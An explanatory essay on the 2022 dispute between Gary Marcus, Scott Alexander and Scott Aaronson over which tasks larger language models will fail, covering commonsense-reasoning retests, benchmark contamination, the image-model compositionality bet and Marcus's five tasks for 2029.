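# Testable predictions about what larger language models will and will not be able to do

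## The 2022 challenge to name tasks that scale would not solve

Researchers and critics disagree about how far the current approach to artificial intelligence (AI) can go, so they make predictions about what future language models will and will not be able to do, which others can check later. In June 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, asked Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI field, which tasks a vastly bigger version of the GPT-3 model would still fail. Marcus answered that it would not be able to take in whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about them. Whether he was right depends on what models can do now and on exactly what he predicted, which is less clear than it looks.

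### Language models, scale and tests

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe the training as a loop. The parameters start out random. The network receives the beginning of a sequence, such as "the cat jumped on the", and guesses the next word. A formula then calculates the loss, a number that is lower for better guesses. A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and the loop repeats. Nobody has to write out correct answers, because the text already contains the next word. After training, engineers measure the loss on text they held back, to check that the model has learned general patterns and has not just memorised its training text. Such a model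 can also answer questions, since an answer is one way to continue a text after a question.

Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, training data and computation while keeping the same basic design. The standard example is the step from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3. The blogger Scott Alexander gives rounded figures of about 1 billion parameters for GPT-2 and 100 billion for GPT-3. Not much else changed. Marcus, a critic of GPT-3, called it more or less a bigger GPT-2 in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* Yet GPT-3 could do things that GPT-2 could not and that nobody had built into it, such as three-digit arithmetic. Results like that gave rise to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that scaling alone will bring such models to human-level ability.

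Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some are enormous. BIG-bench, which came out in the same week as the argument between Alexander and Marcus, had 442 authors. The most common problem with benchmarks is contamination, the presence of test questions, or of discussion of the tested work, in a model's training data. If the answers were in the training text, the model may reproduce them, and the score then measures memory. Contamination is hard to avoid with novels because people write so much about them. In a passage from his blog, archived under the heading *Gary Marcus*, Alexander remarked that existing models could already discuss *Les Misérables*. He took Marcus to mean that a fair test needs a new novel that no one has discussed in writing.

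### The exchange of May and June 2022

Marcus had already published examples of language models' failures before the challenge. In January 2020 he listed simple prompts that GPT-2 continued absurdly. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, the model's output gave the total as five. In August 2020 he and his collaborator Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. In one of their stories, somebody drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and in GPT-3's continuation the drinker is dead. These lists recorded failures of existing models and did not commit Marcus and Davis to any very definite prediction about the next model.

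In May 2022 Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, a postdoctoral researcher on language and deep learning at Edinburgh, asked the field on Twitter for tangible, falsifiable predictions and invited Marcus to join in. Marcus recalls that he offered some, "tied not to time but to architecture", and that Miceli-Barone wanted more. Marcus then asked him to define what counted as the current approach. On 31 May Marcus published *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter offering Musk a $100,000 bet on a list of tasks for 2029, including tasks involving films and novels.

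On 7 June, Alexander described a cycle in *My Bet*: a company releases an impressive model, somebody (usually Marcus) shows it failing at trivial tasks that supposedly need real intelligence, a bigger model then does those tasks, and the critics find new ones. He tried Marcus's old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It handled between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is, and he gave it four and a half out of six on those that the original GPT-3 had failed. For each of the nine GPT-2 prompts, he also tried a similar one of his own, in case OpenAI had put in the right answers by hand.

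Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He granted that later models had corrected many of the examples, but held that they still had the same underlying fault, which was that they had no working picture of the world. He also raised two doubts about the retest. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so it might have added the published examples, and, as Davis pointed out, Alexander had retried only the prompts that the older model got wrong. Alexander's own variants partly address the first doubt, but nothing in his method addresses the second. Davis is correct, because retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not anything that has got worse.

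Marcus said that OpenAI had never given him and Davis the early access it promised, and that they had run their roughly 150 GPT-3 prompts through someone else's account. So when he proposed a bet on the coming GPT-4, he made unrestricted access a condition. He predicted that if the model had basically the same architecture and more data, he and Davis would need no more than a day to find plenty of failures in its reasoning about physics, time and causes.

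Alexander (2022) declined in a second post, published by 11 June, because he expected the same thing. He then asked a question that the lists of failures had left unanswered. If a benchmark contained every reasoning problem one might give a human, and GPT-2 solved 20 per cent of them and GPT-3 solved 40, why shouldn't some later GPT solve them all? Alexander complained that Marcus could not name any specific kind of problem that these models would never solve.

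Aaronson pressed Marcus on the same point, telling him that the most important thing he could do in his reply was to name tasks or benchmarks on which GPT-3 does badly and where "you predict that GPT-10 will do poorly, if no new ideas are added". Marcus said that he had answered this question for Miceli-Barone in May and stood by his answer. He said he would post a YouTube video admitting he had been wrong if GPT-10 was "just like GPT-3, no extra bells and whistles, just bigger" and could still get through entire novels and films, handle subtle, open-ended questions about the characters' motives and conflicts, and "tell us when to laugh".

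The public exchange stopped soon afterwards. In *Open Thread 228*, Alexander listed his own probabilities alongside Marcus's, noted that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days, and said he would drop the subject. He did not take up the GPT-10 prediction.

### What Marcus fixed and what he left open

Miceli-Barone had asked for falsifiable predictions, meaning ones that some observation, specified beforehand, could show to be false. "Bigger models will surprise us with new abilities" does not qualify. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make this complaint about the stronger form of the scaling hypothesis, arguing that no result can count against its supporters until they say which abilities will appear and when. To be useful in a dispute, a prediction must also be one that the other side would bet against. Marcus's offer on GPT-4 was falsifiable, but he and Alexander expected the same outcome,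 so the result could not have shown which of them understood the models better.

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that the exercise made sense at all. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a debate on Aaronson's blog, he objected to fixing one benchmark for an empirical question once and for all. Scientists sharpen their tests as they learn more, and he thought Marcus and Davis were doing just that. This is a good defence of their method if the question is whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, because a test result is then only one piece of evidence among several. Pinker also pointed out that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, while a child needs only about three years of talk. But he separated the question about human language from the engineering question of whether scaling up is the way to build better AI. Aaronson was asking the engineering question,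 and a critic who may always move to a new test can never be proved wrong about it.

A prediction is testable in practice only if it specifies the system and the conditions on it, the task, the pass mark, the date, the judge, and the confidence or stake behind it. For comparison, Alexander had recently made a smaller bet with a reader who goes by Vitor about programs that draw pictures from written descriptions. The terms of that bet are preserved on the archive page *Gary Marcus*.

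| | Alexander's bet with Vitor | Marcus's GPT-10 prediction |
|---|---|---|
| System and conditions | The best image generator of the day, chosen by Alexander | The design of GPT-3, only bigger; no size given |
| Task | Five written scenes, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick; ten images of each | Whole novels and films, subtle questions about the characters, knowing when to laugh; no titles, no questions |
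| Pass mark | At least one image in ten correct in every particular, for three scenes out of five | None |
| Date | 1 June 2025 | None |
| Judge | None named | None named |
| Confidence or stake | A wager | A public admission of error; no probability |

Marcus was strictest about which system could refute him. It had to be an enlarged GPT-3. If engineers added a new mechanism and the resulting model understood novels, he would not have to make the video, and he might even claim the success as support. The condition is legitimate, since Aaronson had asked about a GPT-10 without new ideas, but it shifts much of the dispute to what counts as an addition. GPT-3 handled only text, so a model that could process film for the other half of the test would have to differ from it in more than size. Read strictly, the prediction would be about a machine that cannot exist. A sensible reader will allow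 the extra inputs, as Alexander did when he said explicitly that sensors and longer inputs would not count as a paradigm shift.

"Bigger" is vague too. GPT-3 was a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and seven more steps like that would give GPT-10 about ten trillion trillion parameters. Alexander's guess for the human brain, which he called irresponsible, was 100 trillion. Presumably nobody in the exchange had the larger number in mind. "GPT-10" means a model far larger than GPT-3, but readers have to decide for themselves how much larger.

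Marcus traces the film test to a "comprehension challenge" he set out in *The New Yorker* in 2014. He specified what sort of material the model must take in and what sort of question it must answer, and he plainly meant questions that one cannot answer by looking up a sentence. He did not say whether the novels must be new, and without that requirement a model could pass by drawing on other people's essays about them. He also joined all the requirements with "and", so on a literal reading, a model that discusses any novel brilliantly but misses the jokes in a film has not refuted him. In the letter to Musk, however, he had counted films and novels as separate items.

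With no pass mark, one impressive conversation could count as success and one silly mistake as failure. In the letter, Marcus wanted the machine to answer "reliably" about novels and "accurately" about films, but the GPT-10 version lacks even these loose requirements. It doesn't specify whether the model should match an ordinary viewer or a good critic, or how many wrong answers it may give.

Leaving out the date was deliberate and has some merit. Marcus's claim was about what a kind of machine can do, which doesn't depend on how fast companies raise money and build computers. Without a date, however, his claim can be disproved but never fully confirmed, because whenever a model fails, a supporter of scaling can reply that the next one will be bigger.

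Marcus would post the video himself, so by default he would judge his own prediction. He staked his public reputation, which matters to a professional critic. He gave no probability for the GPT-10 prediction, but in the same post he put 90 per cent on the broader claim that AI needs a paradigm shift.

Aaronson later noticed that Marcus's and Alexander's probabilities were much closer than their rhetoric suggested. Still, there are three distinct views on what to expect of larger models and how to predict it. The first is that scale will be enough, so models of the same design will pass the critics' tests as they grow. Alexander, who put the odds of this close to even, thought Marcus had given no reason to rule it out. Marcus's view is that new ideas will be needed, because extra size will not supply the understanding of people, things and causes that such tests require. The third view is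 that one should forecast measured scores instead of naming tasks because, according to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, one can predict a model's loss but not its specific abilities.

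## The case that larger models will pass the tests

The first argument that scale will be enough is the track record. Most of the failures Marcus listed for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were gone in a newer model. Alexander argued from this record rather than from a deep theory of intelligence. He called himself a dumb pattern-matcher with only a few past experiences to go on, but said they had taught him to be wary whenever Marcus announced that some AI lacked real intelligence because it couldn't do X, Y and Z. He advised anyone who dislikes an AI's performance to wait a year or two. Benjamin Todd repeated the argument in February 2025 in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, adding GPT-4 to the track record.

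A track record like this is more persuasive if nobody can name an exception, so Aaronson pressed Marcus for a task that GPT-10 would fail. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen had already asked people who were certain, after GPT-3 came out in 2020, that human-level AI was decades away, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?"

Marcus named several kinds of problem that, as of June 2022, he held no model had solved: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and avoiding non sequiturs. He regards a category as unsolved as long as he can easily find failures in it, while Alexander looks at whether the share of right answers is going up, so they can both be right about the same model. A commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong,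 suggested settling the dispute with a benchmark. If some class of problems really will stay hard, the commenter argued, somebody should be able to build a benchmark that successive models keep failing.

### Why the improvement might continue

Past corrections are weak evidence about future ones unless there is a reason for the trend to continue. Gwern's reason is that predicting text gets progressively harder and eventually requires understanding. He measures loss in bits per character, which is roughly how uncertain the model remains about the next character. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, learning words to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to a little under 3. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few sentences at a time. People guessing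 the next character achieve about 0.7.

The remaining gap consists of rare errors. If one model picks "he" or "she" at random after the name Janelle and another always picks correctly, any reader would notice the difference, but it amounts to less than 0.02 bits per character. The rest of the gap comes from errors about things like whether ice cream melts in a freezer, whether a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead, and what the schemers at a dinner party know about one another. A model can reach the human figure only by getting such things right, so Gwern asks how anyone could say that such a model did not understand.

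Gwern argues that a big enough model will learn general procedures instead of memorising everything, given enough data and training. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to represent addition itself, so at first it stores sums. But text from the whole internet contains far too many sums to store, and the simplest way to predict them all is to learn a procedure for adding. He expects the same for logic and causation.

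Gwern also lists reasons for doubt. He calls the argument "logically impeccable" but says it had never convinced him. The necessary text might not exist, the models might have to be impossibly large, or this kind of network might stop improving at some mediocre level. GPT-3 changed his mind, but he knew of nobody who had correctly predicted, with numbers, when its new abilities would appear, and he did not know which abilities would come next. His theory therefore gives a reason to expect larger models to reason better, but it doesn't predict which model will first be able to follow a novel.

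Alexander instead compares GPT-3 with people. Marcus thinks GPT-3's silly mistakes show that it lacks a world model, an internal representation of things, people and causes that a system can reason from. Alexander suspects that humans build their world models from the same kind of pattern-matching that GPT-3 does, given enough brainpower. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent against GPT-3's 63, though nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks a part of the brain that adults have. He also cites the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. One peasant was told that all bears are white where there is always snow, but refused to say what colour the bears were in snowy Novaya Zemlya because he had never been there. On this view, people acquire abstract reasoning on top of more basic abilities. The five million years or so between chimpanzees and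 humans were also long enough for brains to grow, but probably too short for a fundamentally new design to evolve.

The comparison with the child is more an illustration than a measurement. The percentages come from fifteen questions, of which a single child got 11 right and the model got 9½. A child and a language model may also get the same score for different reasons.

Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on models resembling people. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer to write poetry. Deep Blue could beat grandmasters but couldn't even play checkers. Machines have repeatedly passed tests without having what people thought the tests required. If the question is whether a model will answer questions about a novel, that is enough for the scaling side, although Marcus would say it is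 a good reason not to care much about the answer.

### What the retests found

Alexander's retests are the main evidence that failures get corrected. Of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer version of GPT-3 clearly got five right. For example, it answered that two trophies plus another make three, and that somebody who grew up in Mykonos speaks Greek. It clearly got two wrong, answering that keys left in a pub were in the owner's purse and that a broken bottle that had lost all its water still held a third of a litre. The remaining two answers are debatable, so the score is between five and seven. One of them was that a person who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, speaks fluent Spanish. Alexander defended this on the grounds that Americans don't tell one another that they are fluent in English. When he asked about the person's first language instead, the model answered English.

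He has a point, because a language model continues a text, and nothing in this text shows that it is meant as a logic puzzle. But rewording gives the tester a lot of freedom. Alexander needed three versions of the question about the keys before he got an answer he could mark as fully correct.

In one of the six prompts from the GPT-3 list, a dining table will not fit through a doorway. The newer version suggested removing the table's legs, whereas the old one had suggested sawing the door in half. The newer version got half a mark on a prompt about a lawyer whose only clean clothes are a bathing suit, because it said that this was not normal court attire but then suggested that the court might be lenient. It got no marks on a prompt in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny objects that he already has one, which it continued with "He will like a bottom."

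Davis had objected that this method could not detect answers that had become worse, so he and Marcus reran everything. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), Davis and Marcus tested the public version of the model on 80 examples and compared the results with their 157 tests from 2020, which covered about the same number of examples, mostly at two settings each. Successes rose from 45 to 50 per cent, failures fell from 45 to 40, and flawed answers stayed at 10. Some answers had become worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer of seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

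They agreed that the errors had become subtler and less bizarre. In one example, somebody posts a photograph of Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928, together. GPT-3's answer dated the photograph to 1928 or later, when no such photograph could exist. They marked strictly, failing an answer about how to eat soup without a spoon only because it suggested asking for a fork. A rise of five points on 80 tests could also easily be due to chance, so the rerun doesn't establish an improvement or rule out a moderate one.

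Testing only old failures also exaggerates improvement, because the model's output is partly random and even the same model would get some of those prompts right on a second run. If every prompt had a 45 per cent chance of success, the old GPT-3 would correct two or three out of six by luck. The true number is probably lower, since prompts that a model has failed tend to be harder. Alexander's four and a half out of six still looks like progress, but less than it first seems. The newer version also differed in more than size. Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

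When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* tested it on all fifteen prompts from Alexander's post, with an instruction to keep its answers short, and judged every answer correct. The first objection in the comments was that the prompts might have been in GPT-4's training data. One commenter replied that a couple of reworded examples had worked just as well. Another was not sure that training on the published posts would have helped GPT-4, since they showed the earlier models' bad answers. But Alexander's post also gave correct answers to most of the prompts.

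New problems avoid this difficulty. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) evaluated the model on 21 reasoning problems and concluded that it could not reason, although he called its improvement over the previous model impressive. As with Marcus's lists, a critic picked the problems, so the results show that GPT-4 made mistakes but not how common they were. Both sides had expected GPT-4 to fix the old mistakes and make new ones, and the results are consistent with that.

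Marcus complained that nobody could explain GPT-4's successes or predict its failures because OpenAI had not disclosed its size, architecture or training data. The lack of disclosure is also a problem for those who argue for scaling, because outsiders who don't know what changed between two models can't credit scale with fixing the earlier one's mistakes.

### Alexander's five predictions

Alexander ended his second post with five predictions and gave each a probability. Three concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. One mentions Marcus's preferred approach, neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols, rules or programs.

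| Prediction | Probability | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model that is significantly better than the best of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Correct |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might for example beat a ten-year-old | 66% | Probably correct by the ten-year-old standard, disputable by the other |
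| The first system that most people agree is AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| The same, and without a paradigm shift in which people deliberately add neurosymbolic systems | 66% | Open |
| The same, and with no further paradigm shift at all, beyond such things as sensors, actuators and room for longer inputs | 40% | Open |

Marcus largely settled the first within a year. A comment on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* quotes him as saying there could be "zero doubt" that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3. He didn't say "significantly" better, but it would be unreasonable to insist on that word now.

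The second test has no pass mark. GPT-4 got all fifteen prompts right where the five-year-old had missed about four, and models have improved a great deal since. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes many news reports that summer of AI systems proving dozens of obscure theorems. It would be surprising if such systems lost to a ten-year-old on questions about trophies and frogs. It is less clear whether they make "few or no" embarrassing errors, since a system can be excellent at mathematics and still say something foolish about a bathing suit. The same post also gives a reason to be careful about declaring predictions settled. Its author had predicted in January that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer she thought this prediction had clearly failed, but when she checked, the result was more ambiguous.

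The last three predictions remain open because there is no general agreement yet that any system is AGI. They are the most informative of the five because each is a narrower version of the one before. Alexander, the best-known defender of scaling in this exchange, gave only a 40 per cent chance that deep learning would reach AGI without another paradigm shift, so he thought scaling would more likely than not fall short. Marcus had put the chance that a paradigm shift would be needed at 90 per cent.

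Even Alexander's 40 per cent allows for a good deal of change. He explained that the AGI's "brain" would not differ much more from the AIs of 2022 than those differed from the AIs of 2015. Google researchers invented the Transformer, the network design behind all the GPT models, in 2017, so by that standard another invention of the same importance might not count as a paradigm shift.

### The bet on image models

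Alexander's bet with Vitor is a rare case in which the two sides agreed on a test in advance and then ran it. It concerned compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator in 2022, could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but it was likely to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt put it on the fox. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. Vitor thought they showed the lack of a world model and that solving them properly might take human-level AI. Vitor also pointed out that Alexander had expected in 2020 that models with 100 trillion parameters would exist by about 2022, and they had not appeared.

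*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reprints the bet's terms more fully than the archived version does. The loser would pay $100, and Gwern would judge if the bettors disagreed. Gwern had argued for the scaling hypothesis, but Vitor evidently didn't mind having him as the judge.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. A Google employee had run the five prompts through two unreleased Google models, Imagen and Parti, with robots in place of people because Imagen would not draw humans. Alexander gave Imagen three out of five, for the cat in a top hat, the llama with a bell on its tail and the farmer with a red basketball. Parti got two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none.

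Alexander's readers objected to his marking, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to label data and rate the output of AI systems, had ten of its raters judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat. They split evenly on the llama because half were not convinced that the object near its tail was a bell attached to the tail. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs were orange. In a separate comparison, twenty raters slightly preferred DALL-E 2's farmer to the one Alexander had counted as a success for Imagen. He withdrew his claim.

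Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, objected that five prompts were too few, that ten attempts at each were too generous, and that Alexander had tried several models and reported the best. Researchers already had a benchmark, Winoground, with 1,600 items by his count, in which a model must match pictures to captions that contain the same words in a different order. People scored about 90 per cent on it, and no model that its creators had tested did much better than chance. Marcus also compared three successes out of five to coin flips. The analogy is poor because a random picture will almost never show a child riding a llama through a desert. But he was right about the ten attempts, and Alexander later agreed that the early models had got some scenes right by coincidence.

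In January 2024 Surge AI tried again with DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. DALL-E 3 did better, but passed only the cat and farmer prompts. Forecasters had expected more. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community estimate of 90 per cent, but the question resolved as "No". By December 2024 Imagen 3 had passed three of the five prompts by Alexander's count, while a LessWrong reader gave it four in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Alexander could no longer reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run its full term.

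On 1 June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt. Gwern ruled that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander then tried a harder prompt, which GPT-4o couldn't get quite right. It described a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth.

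Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted the result of the bet but denied that it showed mastery of compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have been in the training data. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

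Vitor's side lost fairly. Image models did learn to put the lipstick on the fox, without anyone solving AI as a whole first. But it took three years, not a few months, and the result is weak evidence about scale. In his first post, Alexander had guessed more specifically that in a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger, otherwise basically the same, and able to solve all these problems. DALL-E 3 solved two of the five. GPT-4o, which solved them all, was a language model that could also produce images, and so a different kind of system from DALL-E 2. The terms allowed any image generator, so the bet was on progress by any means.

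### What a corrected mistake can prove

The main weakness of the inductive argument is that GPT's successors might correct every mistake Marcus publishes and still lack something essential. Alexander conceded this in the same post that set out the argument, using the example of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot. If a user typed "Hello" an hour into a conversation, ELIZA would greet them as if they had just met. Its makers could fix this in a second version, or perhaps the fix would even emerge without anyone programming it, but the new ELIZA would still have nothing like human intelligence. Alexander suspected that Marcus was wrong, but said that nothing in the post proved it.

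Alexander thought that this counted against Marcus too. If the model can correct all of Marcus's examples and still lack the essential thing, then GPT-3's failures on them were no evidence that GPT-3 lacked it. Marcus can reasonably reply that failures are more informative than successes, because a system with a working picture of the world would not make these mistakes, while a system without one could learn to avoid them one at a time. Alexander would dispute that a working picture of the world prevents such mistakes, since the five-year-old presumably had one and still got about four of the fifteen wrong.

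## The case that new ideas will be needed

Marcus and Davis treat each failure as an example of a lasting kind of failure. When GPT-3 wrote that someone died from drinking grape juice, they classified the error as a failure of biological reasoning. When it suggested sawing a door in half to get a table through, they classified that as a failure of physical reasoning. The other four kinds on Marcus's list range from social reasoning to non sequiturs. They think all six occur because GPT-3 has no world model, so it cannot work out what would happen to the juice, the table or the people.

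*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists every test behind the pair's magazine article, with their marks and comments. In one, heavy rain has soaked a sack of flour, and GPT-3 continues the story with someone spreading the flour on a table and pointing a fan at it. In another, a child's mother was in Barcelona and the father was in Tokyo when the child was born, and GPT-3's continuation gives Tokyo as the birthplace. In a third, somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and the continuation turns into an account of the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

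Marcus and Davis ran GPT-3 at two settings. At the first, it always gives the continuation it rates most probable, and at the second there is some randomness. The two answers often disagreed. The sawn door came from the first setting. At the second, GPT-3 wrote that the table would have to be taken apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. The first setting did better on a prompt about drinking bleach. Its drinker ended up in hospital, while at the second setting the drinker took another gulp and thought it tasted OK.

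A single answer is weak evidence about what a model can do, as Marcus accepts. He compared the method he and Davis used to playing 20 questions and said it could give them "a pretty good hunch" at most. The totals don't help much either, because Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard. They also tried the prompts first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded, without keeping a record, the ones it handled sensibly. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and asked researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark. The list does show that GPT-3 could fail in many different ways on problems that most adults find easy.

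In his letter to Musk, Marcus also argued that more data will not fix this, because there is an enormous amount of data about ordinary situations and very little about any particular unusual one. People can reason their way through an unusual situation, but a system that relies on past examples has none to use. A few weeks before the letter, a Tesla that was driving itself to its owner had crashed into a $3 million jet in a mostly empty airport. Supporters of scaling can answer with Gwern's argument that a big enough model stops storing cases and learns the rule behind them. Much of the dispute is about whether a network that learns only by prediction picks up rules that still work in situations very unlike its examples.

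### Why a corrected example doesn't refute them

Marcus explained the corrected examples by saying that newer models had seen more text and so had a fuller record of how people string words together. That helps with pattern matching, but he saw "zero qualitative change" and expected the new models to fail on new problems of the same kinds, though perhaps it would take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one.

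Marcus had a recent example. In May 2022, researchers found that GPT-3 did much better on some benchmarks if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Marcus was suspicious and asked Davis to look into it. On his first try, Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. In GPT-3's step-by-step answer, somebody must bury the cow, which takes a few hours, and then a new cow must be born, which takes nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

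Others besides Marcus wondered whether OpenAI had corrected some answers by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes a retest of a question about a meaningless correlation. GPT-3 had earlier answered with inventive nonsense about Trump's tweets, the price of krill and North Korean phone users, but in the retest it replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The identical answers could mean that somebody had written the answer in or that the model had become more cautious, so the retest is grounds for suspicion but not proof.

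For these reasons, Marcus can reasonably ignore corrections to his published examples. But if no correction can count against his view, he needs to say what would. He did say that he could retire if language models, without help from symbolic systems, ever stopped being inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, but someone would still have to decide when the evidence showed that this had happened.

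Marcus's offer to bet on GPT-4 is more useful because it includes a procedure. He predicted that he and Davis would find lots of failures if they had a day with the model. Finding almost none would count against his claim. But a determined search turns up rare failures as well as common ones. If a model got 99 out of 100 hard prompts right, and Marcus and Davis tried 150 prompts, about as many as they tried on GPT-3, they would have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. Even if the model were wrong only once in a thousand prompts, the chance would be 14 per cent. People would also fail a test that allowed no mistakes. Finding "lots" of failures would be much harder than finding one, but Marcus didn't say how many he meant.

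A fairer test would give the model and adults the same new problems in all six categories, written before anyone runs the model. If the model matched the adults, and did so again on the next new batch, Marcus could still say that it had no world model. But that would be a claim about how the model works inside, and it would no longer give a reason to expect wrong answers. His predictions need the stronger claim that lacking a world model will keep causing mistakes. If the failures in all six categories have a common cause, that should also affect how scores improve. If companies are only patching examples, scores should rise on published problems and close relatives of them. If scores rise together in all six categories on unpublished problems, patching is a poor explanation.

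### Marcus's odds

Marcus said that the failures of such large and expensive systems were evidence that researchers should seriously consider alternatives. He did not claim to have proved this, and complained that Alexander had attributed the word "prove" to him. Marcus put the probability that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90 per cent, where Alexander's figures implied 60. He put the probability that symbol manipulation, as in the neurosymbolic systems he favours, would play a part at 80 per cent, where Alexander's implied 34. He gave the existing methods (scaling, Transformers and two older kinds of neural network) less than a 20 per cent chance of reaching AGI with "reliable, no-goof reasoning".

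"No-goof" is a demanding standard, since people make mistakes constantly. Marcus thinks that an AGI should do better than humans where humans are particularly bad, so he was not persuaded by Alexander's stories about children and peasants who reason poorly. In the letter to Musk, however, he had asked only for reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" human intelligence. A machine that made as many mistakes as a sensible adult would meet the letter's standard but not the no-goof one.

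He was more careful about Alexander's five predictions. He agreed with the first, that language models would improve. He thought the second was too vague, because a "deep learning based" model could be a hybrid in which deep learning was one mechanism among a dozen. The third, that the first AGI would descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning, had a similar weakness. If the first AGI were half language model and half something like CYC, a long-running project to write down common sense as logical statements, both sides could say it descended from their approach. This is a good objection, and it explains why, of the other four predictions, he accepted only the fourth and fifth, which mention paradigm shifts.

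Marcus named no stake when he accepted. Even odds would have suited both men on the fourth bet, since Alexander put his chance of winning at 66 per cent and it was about 20 by Marcus's figures. The fifth bet is odder because Alexander expected to lose it, giving himself a 40 per cent chance when Marcus gave him about 10. They could still have bet at odds between their estimates, with Alexander putting up $25 against Marcus's $75. By his own figures, each man would then have expected to gain $15 on average.

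Marcus also allowed that he might be right that a shift was needed but wrong about what it would be. Others were more confident than he was that a shift was coming. He mentions Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford PhD student, who put the probability at nearly 100 per cent because GPT-3 had no external memory.

### Five tasks for 2029

Marcus's most detailed prediction that spring was in his letter to Musk, who had said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus and Davis had just written a set of tasks for someone working with Metaculus, and Marcus adapted it into five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029, ordered from the easiest for most people to those that need expertise.

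| What AI will not be able to do in 2029 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, who the characters are and what drives them | Models now accept video; Marcus fixed no films, questions or pass mark |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text | Models now accept book-length text; the terms have the same gaps |
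| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Needs a capable robot as well as a model; good recipes would not count |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries | Models write long programs, but showing that one has no bugs is very hard |
| Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check | AI systems were proving obscure theorems by the summer of 2026, which is a related skill but not the same one |

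Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would manage fewer than three of the five. A few days later, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reported that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, had matched the stake and that others had brought the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet. Musk had not replied by 7 June, so no bet had been made.

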